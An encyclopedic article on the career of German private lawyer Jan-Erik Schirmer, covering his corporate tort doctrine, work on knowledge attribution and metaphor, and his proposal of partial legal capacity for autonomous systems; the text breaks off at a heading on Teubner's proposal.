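# Jan-Erik Schirmer: career and work of a German private lawyer writing on autonomous systems

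## What career led Jan-Erik Schirmer to a chair in private law?

Jan-Erik Schirmer is a German legal scholar who works on private law and company law. Since April 2024 he has held a chair at the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), on the Polish border. Readers who follow the debate on the legal status of artificial intelligence are likely to know him from a series of articles, beginning in 2016, on whether the law should treat robots as holders of rights and duties. Research on that question continues at his chair. The university describes a project there on autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs whose behaviour neither their maker nor their user fixes in advance. The project concerns whether such systems are "highly developed objects" or legal subjects, and who is liable when their use causes damage.

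Four legal terms recur in Schirmer's writing. Private law is the law between private parties, chiefly contract, tort and property. Most German private law is in the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB), in force since 1900. A tort (Delikt) is a wrong outside contract that obliges the wrongdoer to pay for the harm, as when a careless cyclist injures a pedestrian. A legal person (juristische Person) is an organisation, such as a company, that has legal rights and duties of its own. Legal capacity (Rechtsfähigkeit) is the ability to hold rights and duties. Under German law, a human being has legal capacity from birth and a limited company acquires it on entry in the commercial register, but a vehicle has none, even if it drives itself. Once registered, the company can own a van, owe rent and sue its suppliers in its own name.

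### Studies, doctorate and practical training, 2007–2016

Schirmer received a doctorate from the Free University of Berlin and a habilitation, the later qualification for a professorship, from Humboldt University, also in Berlin. Schirmer's curriculum vitae (*Lebenslauf*) from Europa-Universität Viadrina has the fullest set of dates.

Schirmer studied law at the Free University from October 2007 to March 2012. German law students traditionally finish with the first state examination rather than a bachelor's or master's degree. A state examination office sets the part worth 70 per cent of the grade, and the university examines the rest in a specialist field the student chooses. Schirmer focused on company law, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Curriculum Vitae*, a short profile from his later years as an assistant there.

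Examination grades matter greatly in German legal careers, and law faculties generally want a result well above the average before they admit anyone to a doctorate. In May 2012 the Free University's law department gave Schirmer its graduates' prize as the best candidate of his examination round. He had already won a teaching prize, which is less usual for a student. The department awarded it in May 2011 for the best teaching of the winter semester 2010/11, during his time as a student tutor with teaching duties from April 2009 to July 2011.

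In April 2012, directly after the examination, Schirmer became a research assistant (wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter) to Gregor Bachmann, a professor of civil and company law at the Free University. A German chair includes a small staff of assistants, who support the professor's research, teach small groups of students and write their own theses. Schirmer taught such groups from the start until July 2021, covering civil law, company law and the law of corporate groups and restructurings. From February 2013 to October 2014 he also held a doctoral scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes (German Academic Scholarship Foundation), which supports gifted students and doctoral candidates.

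The Free University awarded Schirmer's doctorate in April 2015 with the top grade, summa cum laude. In Germany, a doctorate in law rests mainly on one long thesis, which the candidate must also publish. The academic publisher Mohr Siebeck published Schirmer's as *Das Körperschaftsdelikt* (2015), "corporate body tort". The 270-page book is about how the law should hold companies and their managing directors liable for harm.

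The thesis won two prizes. In November 2015 the law department gave it the Promotionspreis, its award for the best dissertation of the year. In December 2016 the Ernst-Reuter-Gesellschaft, the Free University's association of friends and alumni, gave it the Ernst-Reuter-Preis. The CV lists this second prize as the award for the best dissertation in the social sciences in 2015, while Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Curriculum Vitae*, a later profile than the one from the assistant years, lists it as the prize for the best dissertation at the Free University in the 2016 academic year. The CV's description is probably the better guide because it is narrower and more exact. The years differ, but they are compatible, since the thesis dates from 2015 and the award from the end of 2016.

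Schirmer began his practical legal training some months before he received his doctorate. Anyone who wants to become a judge, public prosecutor or attorney in Germany normally has to complete the Referendariat, two years of paid placements in courts, a prosecutor's office, a public authority and a law firm, and then pass a second state examination. Schirmer trained from November 2014 to November 2016 under the Kammergericht, Berlin's highest court for civil and criminal cases, and passed the second examination at the end, which made him a fully qualified lawyer. An academic career does not strictly require this examination, though many German law professors have passed it.

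Schirmer kept his post with Bachmann until October 2016, so his two years of training overlapped almost entirely with the assistant's job. He also made his first research stay abroad in this period. From July to September 2016 he was a visiting researcher at the Tanzanian-German Centre for East African Legal Studies at the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, where he also taught master's students an introductory course on German private law. The timing would fit the last, elective placement of the training, which trainees may spend abroad, but his CV lists the stay only as a research visit.

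### Assistant and habilitation at Humboldt University, 2016–2022

In November 2016, the month his training ended, Schirmer moved across the city to Humboldt University, where he again worked at Bachmann's chair. Until June 2021 he was a wissenschaftlicher Assistent, the usual title for someone working towards a habilitation. He spent a little over nine years on Bachmann's staff across the two universities, and his work centred on company law throughout.

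The habilitation is a step in a German academic career with no real counterpart in Britain or the United States. It comes after the doctorate, usually takes several years and normally requires a second book on a different subject from the first. A faculty that accepts the work certifies that the scholar can teach a named set of subjects independently. For a long time the habilitation was the only regular route to a chair. Universities can now appoint people by other routes, such as junior professorships, but in law the habilitation is still the normal one.

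During these years Schirmer's teaching grew from small groups to full lecture courses. From April 2019 he lectured to students in the first part of the degree on commercial law, company law and the general part of the BGB (the rules on persons, contracts and declarations that apply across the whole code). From September 2019 he also taught in the university's revision programme for the state examination, where his subjects included family law and inheritance law. In October 2019 he began teaching courses for students specialising in company law, including one on the company law of the European Union.

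In March 2017 Schirmer joined the selection committee of the Studienstiftung, the foundation that had paid for part of his doctorate. From October 2017 to September 2020 he was a member of a research project on regional integration in East Africa that linked the universities of Dar es Salaam and Bayreuth and received funding from Germany's development ministry. He also worked on two successful funding applications there. He also joined the Zukunftsfakultät ("future faculty"), a group attached to the law programme of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, the city's institute for advanced study. Humboldt's profiles give 2017 as the year he joined, while his CV gives January 2018. Since September 2020 he has been a member of the Forum Junges Gesellschaftsrecht, a forum for younger company-law scholars at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law.

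From August to December 2018 Schirmer was a visiting researcher at Yale Law School. In October and November he co-led a reading group there on climate change litigation in Europe. This is the earliest item on climate in his CV, and it came almost three years before his funded project on sustainability. The following summer he led a working group on figures of speech in the law at a Studienstiftung summer academy, with the legal person as its example. His doctoral book and his articles on robots are also mainly about what lawyers mean when they call something other than a human being a "person".

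In July 2021 the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (German Research Foundation, DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research, began funding a post for Schirmer at Humboldt for his project "Nachhaltiges Privatrecht" (sustainable private law). The post came through the Eigene Stelle ("own position") scheme, in which researchers apply with a project and the grant covers their salary at a host university. The scheme suits people who have finished as assistants but do not yet have a chair, because they do not have to work for a professor.

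This grant explains a small discrepancy between the university's pages. In the CV, the assistant post ends in June 2021, but the current staff profile, Europa-Universität Viadrina's *Prof. Dr. Jan-Erik Schirmer*, dates his years at Humboldt to 2016–2022. The later date includes the DFG post, which was also at Humboldt and followed the assistant post without a break.

Schirmer completed the habilitation at Humboldt University in July 2022, seven years after the doctorate. It covers civil law, commercial and company law, and legal theory. The first two are unsurprising for an assistant to Bachmann. Legal theory is more telling because it deals with assumptions underlying the BGB, including what makes something a legal subject. Schirmer's work on autonomous systems draws on both legal theory and doctrine, and Viadrina describes its research project on these systems as being at the intersection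 of the two. Schirmer came to AI as a private lawyer, and the CV lists no degrees or posts outside law, such as in computer science or engineering.

Mohr Siebeck published Schirmer's habilitation book, on sustainability in private law, in 2023, and it is free to read online, according to *Publikationen*, Europa-Universität Viadrina's list of Schirmer's publications. Schirmer meanwhile became a Privatdozent at Humboldt, a title for scholars who have the habilitation and the right to teach but no chair. The title itself carries no salary, and many who hold it spend years moving between temporary posts.

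### The way to a chair, 2022–2024

Schirmer held that position fairly briefly and spent the first months on climate and sustainability. In October and November 2022 he was a visiting researcher at the University of Oxford's Sustainable Law Programme and Commercial Law Centre. He stayed with the programme as an external research associate until March 2024. In February 2023 he joined Global Perspectives on Corporate Climate Legal Tactics, a research project of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law in London.

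Schirmer then held two stand-in professorships. When a chair falls vacant, a German university often asks a scholar with a habilitation to teach its courses for a semester or two while it searches for a permanent holder. This arrangement (Vertretung) gives the stand-in experience of the job but no claim to the chair. Schirmer stood in for a professorship of civil law and German legal history at the University of Münster in the summer semester of 2023, from April to September. From October 2023 to March 2024 he stood in for a professorship of civil, commercial and economic law at Viadrina. Viadrina's staff profile lists Münster among his "visiting positions", together with Yale, Oxford and Dar es Salaam, which is a little misleading because the Münster post was a teaching job and the other three were research stays.

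German universities fill permanent chairs by issuing a call (Ruf), a formal offer to the candidate chosen after a public competition. The candidate negotiates salary, staff and equipment, and may decline. Scholars with calls from two universities can compare terms, and a second call counts as a distinction even if declined, so German academics list refusals in their CVs. Schirmer's CV lists one, from March 2024, when he declined a call from Leuphana University Lüneburg to a professorship of civil law and transnational economic law. The post was graded W3, the highest pay grade for German professors.

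He took up the chair at Viadrina the next month, twelve years after his first state examination. It is the Chair of Civil Law, Commercial and Corporate Law, Compliance and Sustainability, where compliance means the measures a company takes to make sure its own people follow the law. The professorship Schirmer had filled temporarily over the winter did not have compliance or sustainability in its name. Universities often adjust a chair's name to the person they appoint, and the new name closely matches Schirmer's publications, but the CV does not show whether the two are the same post.

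Schirmer reviews for the DFG and Oxford University Press and remains on the Studienstiftung's selection committee. He has also lectured abroad, including in Beijing and at Harvard Law School. His chair at Viadrina runs a lecture series, "§peakers for Sustainability", whose guests have included Roda Verheyen, a lawyer known for climate cases.

As of October 2026, Schirmer still held the Chair of Civil Law, Commercial and Corporate Law, Compliance and Sustainability at Europa-Universität Viadrina. The 2026 news on the chair includes no new post or prize for him, but does include a public talk, "Are Companies Liable for Climate Change?", at the Long Night of the Sciences in Berlin on 6 June 2026.

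## What did Schirmer argue about companies that cause harm?

Schirmer's doctoral book, *Das Körperschaftsdelikt*, deals with a basic difficulty that arises in tort law because a company acts only through people. When the managing director of a building firm carelessly damages a neighbour's wall in the course of the firm's business, the question is whether the company, the director, or both committed the tort. The answer determines whom the neighbour can sue and, if the firm has run out of money, whether a claim is worth anything.

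The central provision is § 31 BGB. It makes an association liable when its board, a board member or another representative appointed under its constitution harms an outsider while carrying out their duties, if the law requires compensation for the act. The section is part of the rules on associations, but the courts also apply it to companies. Lawyers use the term "organs" for the people and bodies through which an organisation acts. § 31 makes the organisation liable but does not specify whether the organ is liable too.

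Whether an act requires compensation depends on other provisions. The most important is § 823(1) BGB, under which anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health, property or similar right owes damages. It does not cover purely financial loss. Claims for such loss must usually rely on § 823(2), which covers breaches of a statute meant to protect people like the victim, or § 826, which covers intentional harm that offends good morals.

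### The prevailing doctrine

On the usual reading, as Schirmer describes it, liability under § 31 takes two forms. If the director commits the tort directly, the director owes damages like anyone else, and the company joins the debt (Schuldbeitritt) as a second debtor for the same sum. If the harm comes from the breach of a Verkehrspflicht, a duty to take reasonable precautions against dangers one creates or controls, responsibility starts with the company itself. For example, a company that runs a building site has a duty to fence it off, and the director's carelessness in doing so counts as the company's own. Whether the director also owes the victim damages is a separate question.

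Law students learn to treat claims against a director and claims against the company separately. In *Referendarexamensklausur*, Körber and Effer-Uhe (2006) base an exam case on the well-known "Honda" product liability ruling. They first examine the injured person's claim against one managing director, including how the directors had divided their duties among themselves, and then the company's liability under § 31.

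There are reasons to treat the two situations differently. A director who runs over a cyclist on the way to a customer has broken a duty that binds every driver, and there seems to be no good reason why a seat on the board should remove that duty. Holding the director liable also lets the victim claim against the director as well as the company. Organising the business properly is different, because it is a task the director has taken on for the company.

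Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), explained why it limits directors' personal liability to outsiders in *Unlauterer Wettbewerb einer GmbH* (2014), a judgment on doorstep selling. A gas supplier alleged that salespeople working for a rival's marketing firm had misled households into switching, and it sued the firm and its sole managing director. The BGH ruled in the director's favor. Under § 43 of the statute on limited companies, a managing director must ensure that the company obeys the law, but the court held that this duty is in principle owed to the company and not to outsiders. It added that general liability for the company's breaches of competition law would expose directors to a risk they could hardly calculate.

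Knowing of the breaches was not enough either, a departure from the court's earlier case law. Directors are still personally liable if they take part in the wrong or set up a business model designed to break the law. They may also be liable if they deliberately avoid learning the facts, for instance by living permanently abroad, or if they personally promised to protect an outsider. Blöse (2014), in *Die Außenhaftung des GmbH-Geschäftsführers*, presents the law to business advisers in much the same way, with liability to the company as the rule and liability to third parties as the exception.

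### The building materials case

Directors had reason to worry about the exception because of the BGH's "Baustoff" (building material) judgment of 5 December 1989. A supplier had delivered materials to a building company on credit and kept ownership of them until payment. A supplier's ownership ends once the builder fixes the materials into a customer's house, so such contracts usually give the supplier the builder's claim for payment against the customer instead. This builder had agreed with its customer not to transfer such claims to anyone, so the supplier lost the materials and got nothing in exchange. The supplier sued the builder's managing director, and the BGH held that a director could be personally liable under § 823(1) for failing to organise the business so that it respected suppliers' property.

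The judgment meant that outsiders might be able to sue over poor organisation, even though the duty to organise a company properly is owed to the company. Gregor Bachmann, the professor for whom Schirmer worked, called it the "great spectre" of directors' liability to third parties. On 10 July 2012 the same division of the court, the Sixth Civil Senate, took a more reassuring line, holding that managing directors and board members do not owe outsiders a duty to prevent financial loss merely because of their position.

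Schirmer, by then a few months into his job as an assistant, responded in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a leading legal weekly. Europa-Universität Viadrina lists the article as "Abschied von der 'Baustoff-Rechtsprechung' des VI. Zivilsenats?", or "Farewell to the Sixth Civil Senate's 'Baustoff' case law?" The question was justified, because the court could narrow the 1989 judgment without giving it up. The supplier in that case had lost property, which § 823(1) protects, while the 2012 ruling was about purely financial loss. In the 2014 case the BGH cited "Baustoff", the decision that had alarmed directors, for the principle that a director's duty runs to the company. This use of the decision protected directors, but not completely, since the BGH also cited it for the exception in special circumstances.

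### A single corporate tort

Schirmer rejects the split between the two forms of liability, arguing that the prevailing doctrine looks progressive but relies on inherited authorities and remains partly rooted in the nineteenth century. Much of the book therefore examines where the precedents came from. Schirmer traces the rule that directors are personally liable for harm they cause themselves from the BGH back to the Reichsgericht, the supreme civil court of the German Empire, and a case about the Börsenverein, the booksellers' trade association. That judgment predated the BGB and depended on a provision of a Saxon statute on legal persons. Schirmer calls the line of cases built on it "houses on sand".

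A rule can be right even if its origins are weak, and everyone's duty not to injure others seems a better foundation for this one than an old judgment. Schirmer responds by testing whether other areas of German law follow the principle that individuals always answer first for their own acts. He looks at unjust enrichment, for example where a business profits from another's trade mark or a celebrity's picture without permission. He also looks at the law on people who knowingly conduct someone else's affairs for their own benefit, where the courts treat the company itself as the wrongdoer. Neither area fits the principle. This is a fair point against calling it universal, but a weaker argument about physical injury, since giving up a profit differs from paying for a broken leg.

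Schirmer also compares English and French law, and finds that in both the company's liability is the rule and the director's the exception. His main English example is *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods*, in which the House of Lords in 1998 refused to hold a director liable for his company's negligent business advice because he had not personally assumed responsibility for it. The case supports Schirmer on advice and financial loss, but less so on accidents, because a director who carelessly injures someone in England is normally personally liable.

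Nineteenth-century jurists debated what a legal person is. Friedrich Carl von Savigny regarded it as a fiction, something the law treats as a person for limited purposes such as owning property. On this view, a legal person has no will and so cannot commit a wrong. Otto von Gierke saw associations as real entities that act through their organs and can therefore commit wrongs. Fleischer, in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*, traces the two theories across several legal systems and finds that courts and scholars still draw on their arguments. Schirmer thinks it is time to abandon both theories. He argues that the drafters of the BGB wrote § 31 as a practical compromise and left the theoretical question open, so lawyers today are free to interpret the provision according to the purposes of tort law and company law.

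Schirmer proposes reading the law as containing a single corporate tort, in which § 31 concentrates liability on the company as a legal person. An organ, such as a director, is liable only for intentional harm or for breaching a protective statute. Liability depends on who creates and controls the risk, which in business is normally the company, and no longer on whether the director caused the harm directly or failed to organise.

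Company law partly supports the model. A limited company's shareholders do not pay its debts, and directors who manage badly owe damages to the company, which can decide whether to pursue them. A direct claim by outsiders conflicts with both rules. But a newer provision, § 31a(2) BGB, is hard to reconcile with the model. It entitles unpaid or barely paid board members of associations to have the association take over their debts to injured outsiders, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The legislature evidently assumed that such board members can be personally liable for ordinary carelessness, since otherwise they would have no such debts for the association to take over.

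### One supplier, two models

The building materials case shows how much the models differ, especially if the facts are changed slightly. Suppose the director, driving a forklift, carelessly smashes pallets of tiles that still belong to the supplier. Under the prevailing doctrine, the director and the company are both liable for the full price because the director damaged the supplier's property. Under Schirmer's model, only the company is liable because the director was careless but meant no harm.

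On the facts of the 1989 case, the tiles end up in a customer's bathroom and the supplier loses its security. The company is liable under both the prevailing doctrine and Schirmer's view. Under the prevailing doctrine, the director's personal liability is uncertain. It was possible after "Baustoff", but since 2012 a court would look harder for special circumstances. As with the forklift, Schirmer would give the supplier a claim against the director only if the director had meant to deprive it of its security or had broken a protective statute.

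This matters little to the supplier while the company can pay. If the company is insolvent, the supplier has to share what is left with the other creditors. If the supplier has lost €100,000 and unsecured creditors receive 5 per cent, a claim against the company alone gets it €5,000. With a claim against the director as well, it can try to recover the other €95,000 from the director's own assets or liability insurance. Schirmer's model thus moves the risk of insolvency from the director to the victim, which seems to me the most serious objection to it.

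The supplier could have asked for cash in advance, but a passer-by hit by a falling roof tile had no such choice. Protecting directors but not employees would also be unfair. An employee who smashes the tiles with the forklift is personally liable to the supplier under § 823(1), even if the employer must often cover the cost in the end. On the other hand, a director is often a salaried manager who never shared in the profits and who could lose a house through a moment's carelessness.

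The exception for protective statutes softens the result, because it covers some of the statutes that matter most in a failing company. Directors must file for insolvency in good time, and those who file late are personally liable to creditors under § 823(2). According to Bitter (2018), creditors whose claims arose before the duty to file can recover only the amount by which the delay reduced their share of the assets. This amount is almost impossible to calculate, and in practice nobody claims it. Creditors who dealt with the company after the duty arose can recover much more. A supplier who delivered in that period can recover from the director what the goods cost to buy or make, though not normally the profit. The law is unsettled for tort victims, since they never relied on the company's ability to pay. Bitter does not think that a direct contract with the company is strictly necessary.

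A case the BGH decided on 9 November 2023 shows why victims look for protective statutes. An investor had put money into the German subsidiaries of a Swiss company, none of which had the required banking licence. According to PwC's *Unzuständigkeit schützt vor Organ-Haftung nicht*, all the companies had become insolvent, so the investor sued the man who had been a director of the parent and managing director of the subsidiaries. The licensing rule is a protective statute, so Schirmer's model would probably allow a claim like this too, though it would leave victims of ordinary carelessness without one.

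### What a company knows, and the picture of a body

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew as well as on what they did. For example, a seller who conceals a known defect cannot rely on a clause excluding liability for it. In a company, one employee may know that a plot of land is contaminated while another signs the contract of sale without knowing. Whether the company itself counts as knowing is a question of what lawyers call attribution of knowledge (Wissenszurechnung). Schirmer published a four-page article on the subject in 2015. Its title, as listed by Europa-Universität Viadrina, translates as "Short thoughts on hidden thoughts: the attribution of knowledge is back!"

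The BGH's approach to contracts starts from the principle that someone who deals with an organisation should be neither worse nor better off than someone who deals with a single person. An organisation must therefore record important information and pass it on. If it doesn't, the court may treat it as knowing what was in its files. The court is stricter about intentional harm under § 826. In 2016 it refused to establish the required state of mind by combining what different employees knew, and required that one person for whom the company is liable under § 31 had that state of mind.

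This became very important in practice after September 2015, when Volkswagen admitted using software that reduced diesel emissions during official tests. Most customers had bought from dealers and had no contract with the manufacturer, so they relied on § 826 and had to show what "Volkswagen" had known and intended. In May 2020 the BGH found the company liable, partly because Volkswagen had not given enough detail about who had known of the software.

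Schirmer and Philipp Pauschinger published an article on the scandal that year in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, a long-established private-law journal. The article's title means "In the grip of the metaphor: a (different) story of the legal person and the diesel scandal". The metaphor in "legal person" is easy to overlook because lawyers use the term every day. In *Ein Beitrag zur Metapher in der Rechtssprache*, Szubert treats "person" as the metaphor on which the whole theory of legal persons rests, and discusses the jurist Paul Kirchhof's demand that legislators remove metaphors from statutes.

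How people picture a company can affect the outcome of a case. Anyone who imagines it as a human body will tend to see the board as the head and the engineers as the hands, and so conclude that the company "knew" about the software only if the board did. A company whose board is never told bad news then looks innocent. Someone who imagines the same company as a filing system will ask whether the information was in it and who should have passed it on, and may well find the company liable on the same facts. Neither picture is an argument, but each affects which question seems relevant. The BGH's strict line on § 826 does not depend on the body picture, however. One can defend it on the ground that a finding of immoral conduct requires somebody who actually behaved immorally.

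Calling a director an "organ" of the company can lead to the same kind of reasoning about liability. If the director is like the company's hand, the director's act is the company's act, and the director is not separately liable. That would support Schirmer's corporate tort, although in the book he argues from the purposes of liability rather than from theories of what a company really is.

Schirmer wrote on metaphor twice more in these years. A 2020 essay for a volume honouring the company lawyer Christine Windbichler links metaphors to liability for human rights abuses in corporate groups. German lawyers call a parent company the "mother" and its subsidiaries "daughters". The metaphor suggests that a subsidiary answers for itself, like a grown-up daughter, even though the parent company may own all of its shares and appoint its managers. A 2022 chapter, "Metaphors Lawyers Live By", connects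 cognitive linguistics, the study of language as part of how people think, with the difficulty of being objective in legal reasoning. Its title echoes *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people use metaphors to think, not just to decorate what they say.

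## How did Schirmer come to write about robots and AI?

Schirmer published his first article on robots, "Rechtsfähige Roboter?" ("Robots with legal capacity?"), in 2016, a year after his doctoral book and while he was still in practical training. The seven-page article appeared in the *JuristenZeitung* (JZ), a journal for all branches of German law. Hanzl and Reinisch (2021) show in *Rechtsfähigkeit von KI* that German lawyers had already been discussing legal personality for software since at least 2002. In 2015, Jens Kersten had argued in the JZ that the law should recognise autonomous machines as legal subjects.

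In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, the short English summary of his argument published in August 2019, Schirmer gives no personal reason for taking up the subject. It is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, that his work on company law led him to it. He had just spent years on how something that is not a human being can commit a wrong, and he would later use a kind of company as his model for the robot.

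*Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* (Forster and Rieder, 2021) cites the 2016 article for the view that a robot which concludes contracts is its user's agent (Stellvertreter). In German law, an agent makes its own declaration in someone else's name. A mere object cannot do that, so this view implies that the robot has some legal capacity.

### Automated driving, 2017–2018

Schirmer's next two articles on machines were about cars. In June 2017 an amendment to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) allowed drivers to hand control to an automated system and turn their attention from the road. They had to stay alert enough to take over when the system asked them to, or when obvious circumstances required it. Schirmer's article that year was titled, roughly, "Eyes open in automated driving! The Road Traffic Act amendment is a lemon". The rule is awkward for drivers because they may read e-mails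 at the wheel but must notice an obvious malfunction, and they have no clear idea how much attention a court would consider enough after a crash.

The 2018 article discusses what remains of the liability of vehicle keepers. Under § 7 StVG, the keeper, usually the person who runs the car at their own expense, pays for injury and damage from its operation even without fault. The main exception is force majeure. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can therefore claim from the keeper, and in practice from the keeper's compulsory insurance, whether a human or a program was steering. Road victims therefore face hardly any responsibility gap. It is less clear whether a keeper who only chose the destination is still the right person to pay.

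Gerhard Wagner, a professor at Humboldt University, where Schirmer was then an assistant, thinks the cost should move to the manufacturer. In *Robot Liability*, Wagner (2018) reasons that the manufacturer determines how a whole fleet behaves and may be the only one able to prevent accidents. But under European product liability law the victim must show a defect, and it is hard to say when a driving algorithm is defective. Comparing it with a human driver is misleading, because algorithms avoid many human errors but cause accidents that a human would have avoided. If courts compare it with other algorithms, only the best one on the market passes, and every other manufacturer bears the full cost of its accidents.

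Schirmer also gave talks about robots. The list from Europa-Universität Viadrina includes one at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin in October 2017, titled "Rechtsfähige Roboter". In November 2018 he gave another, "Autonomous Agents as Legal Persons? A Functional Approach", at a Japanese-French-German symposium on AI in Tokyo. The functional approach in its subtitle was the main idea of what he published next. In 2019 he published a second JZ article and posts on the Oxford Business Law Blog and Verfassungsblog, a German forum on public law. He then wrote a chapter in English for *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Wischmeyer and Rademacher (2020).

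Schirmer seems to have kept the same basic position between 2016 and 2019 while developing it further. In 2016 he treated robots as agents, and in 2019 he still saw them as acting on someone else's behalf. By then he had fitted that role into a general account of legal subjects and drafted a section for the German Civil Code (BGB).

### The humanization trap

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run. Under this status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea met strong resistance, including an open letter to the Commission from 285 people in various academic fields.

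Schirmer agrees with the Parliament that responsibility gaps exist and that legal personality could solve many of the doctrinal problems. But he opposes making robots legal persons because of what he calls the "humanization trap". He argues that personality in Western legal systems is primarily a matter of morality, which demands that the law treat human beings, and to some extent their associations, as persons. A legal person is also presumed to have the rights other persons have, so anyone who wants to withhold one must justify it. If robots were persons, lawyers would have to explain why a warehouse robot has no right to rest breaks and why a chatbot has no constitutional right to free speech.

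Companies are a counterexample. A limited company is a legal person, yet it cannot marry, and few people would ask why. Article 19(3) of the German constitution extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons only as far as the nature of each right permits. Zobl and Lysakowski, two Swiss authors whom Hanzl and Reinisch discuss, would limit the rights of electronic persons in the same way, giving them no right to life or to a family. The trap is therefore less certain than Schirmer suggests. But the company example also supports him a little, because German companies hold rights against the state, such as property and occupational freedom, and denying them any right requires an argument based on the nature of that right.

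### Partial legal capacity and the company in formation

Schirmer proposes giving robots a status between object and person that German law already has, called partial legal capacity (Teilrechtsfähigkeit). An entity with this status holds only the rights and duties that its function calls for. Lawyers would start from no rights and justify each one they add, whereas with full personality they start from all rights and justify each one they remove. Anyone who thought a robot's function required worker protection, for example, would have to justify granting it. Schirmer compares this approach to the principle, associated with the Bauhaus school of architecture, that form follows function.

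His standard example is the company in formation (Vorgesellschaft). Suppose two engineers sign the notarised articles of a limited company on 1 March and the court enters it in the commercial register on 10 May. Until then, the limited company as such does not exist. But the engineers need to rent a workshop sooner, and they must pay in capital before the court will register the company. German courts therefore treat the company in formation as a legal subject of its own kind. It can rent the workshop, buy a lathe and employ a mechanic, and its contracts pass to the limited company on registration. It lacks whatever depends on registration, most importantly the founders' full protection from the company's debts.

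The comparison with a robot is imperfect. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, notes that the company in formation and the unborn child, another standard case of partial capacity, are both entities "in the making". A delivery robot will never become anything else. Her other examples, the civil-law partnership and the association of flat owners, are permanent, so they fit better. But all the companies and associations are funded by the people who form them, whereas a robot has no assets unless someone gives it some.

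Mocanu also retells the history of the concept. Jurists defined it in the 1930s, and a distorted version was used to deprive Jews of their rights. After the war, courts still applied the concept to the unborn and to companies in formation. A status that begins with no rights is intolerable for human beings, but Schirmer wants it only for machines, where starting without rights is what makes it attractive.

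Mocanu's main objection is that partial legal capacity for AI makes sense only under the newer "bundle theory" of legal personhood. On the traditional view, an entity either is a legal person or is not. The bundle theory instead treats personhood as a cluster of separate elements, such as being owed duties, owing duties to others and being able to perform legal acts. No single element is necessary, so different entities can have different bundles. On this theory, a system with partial capacity may be a person with a small bundle.

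That would be a problem for Schirmer, who needs the difference between a person and a mere legal subject to avoid the trap. If the difference is only a matter of size, the moral weight of the word "person" might return. His practical point about who must justify what would still hold, because lawmakers can require a reason for each new element whatever they call the result. Mocanu prefers to speak of a gradient, in which the kind of right matters as well as the number. She also suggests registers that record the functions of AI systems, since "function" is otherwise easy to interpret too broadly.

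### Sophisticated servants

If legal capacity follows function, the capacity of autonomous systems depends on what they are for. Schirmer describes today's systems as "sophisticated servants". A self-driving car does not drive for the sake of driving, and a trading algorithm trades for the account of the person or company that deploys it. Such systems act autonomously but on a master's behalf, so in his view they should be legal subjects only as far as this role requires. He can imagine future systems that need protection from their masters, but does not regard this as urgent.

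The second JZ article, "Von Mäusen, Menschen und Maschinen" ("Of mice, men and machines"), sets out the theory behind this. According to Hanzl and Reinisch, Schirmer makes "legal subject" the top category and divides it into persons, both natural and legal, and non-persons with partial capacity. A system belongs to the second group if the law can address it directly as a point of reference in communication. He argues that autonomous systems usually meet this condition because they take in and process information and interact with their surroundings.

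The article ends by proposing a new § 90b BGB. It would state that autonomous systems are not persons, but that the rules on auxiliary persons (Hilfspersonen), people who act for someone else, apply to them correspondingly unless the law provides otherwise. The model is evidently § 90a BGB, under which animals are not things but the rules on things apply to them correspondingly. § 90a takes animals out of the category of things, whereas § 90b would keep machines out of the category of persons while treating them like human helpers for limited purposes.

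### A contract concluded by software

Suppose a bakery chain uses a program to buy flour. The program is allowed to choose the supplier, when to buy and how much, and to pay up to €400 a tonne. One night it accepts a mill's offer of 50 tonnes at €380 a tonne, and nobody at the bakery knows until morning. A contract under the BGB needs two matching declarations of intent, and it is hard to say who made the bakery's.

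Most German lawyers would attribute the program's declaration to the bakery, which chose to use the program. Forster and Rieder think this can be doubtful if the program is highly autonomous. The program is not a messenger, because a messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has already made, and here the program produced it. Under Schirmer's approach, the program is an agent. It makes the declaration in the bakery's name and within its authority, so the contract binds the bakery and the mill. For this, the program needs only the capacity to represent someone else, so it does not get the capacity to own flour or owe money.

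The new status leads to the same result as the prevailing doctrine for the €19,000 deal, but to a different one when the program exceeds its authority. Suppose the program is authorized to pay up to €400 a tonne but agrees to pay €460, and the mill had no reason to rely on a higher limit. Under agency law, the contract does not bind the bakery unless the bakery approves it. If the bakery refuses and the mill can sell the flour elsewhere for only €380, the mill loses €80 a tonne, or €4,000 in total. § 179 BGB normally lets the mill claim from the agent who lacked authority, but this agent has no money. Forster and Rieder identify a liability gap here.

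Treating the program as a servant does not close the gap and may even create it, because under the prevailing doctrine the mill has a better chance of holding the bakery to its own declaration. The BGB offers a partial answer, since it already permits agents who cannot pay. A sixteen-year-old can validly buy flour for a bakery, and if the teenager exceeds his or her authority, § 179(3) generally excludes a claim against him or her. The law accepts that risk for human agents, but it would be much larger with programs that make thousands of purchases a night, and lawmakers would probably have to make the operator liable.

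Hanzl and Reinisch report that Thomas Riehm, a German private lawyer who firmly opposes legal capacity for AI, also doubts that partial capacity can close every gap. Riehm regards separating assets as the main purpose of creating a legal subject, and adds that the law would have to identify each system clearly. This is difficult with software. If the bakery runs forty copies of the purchasing program on rented servers and updates them every week, it is hard to say whether the bakery has one agent or forty.

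### Teubner's proposal and Auer's reply

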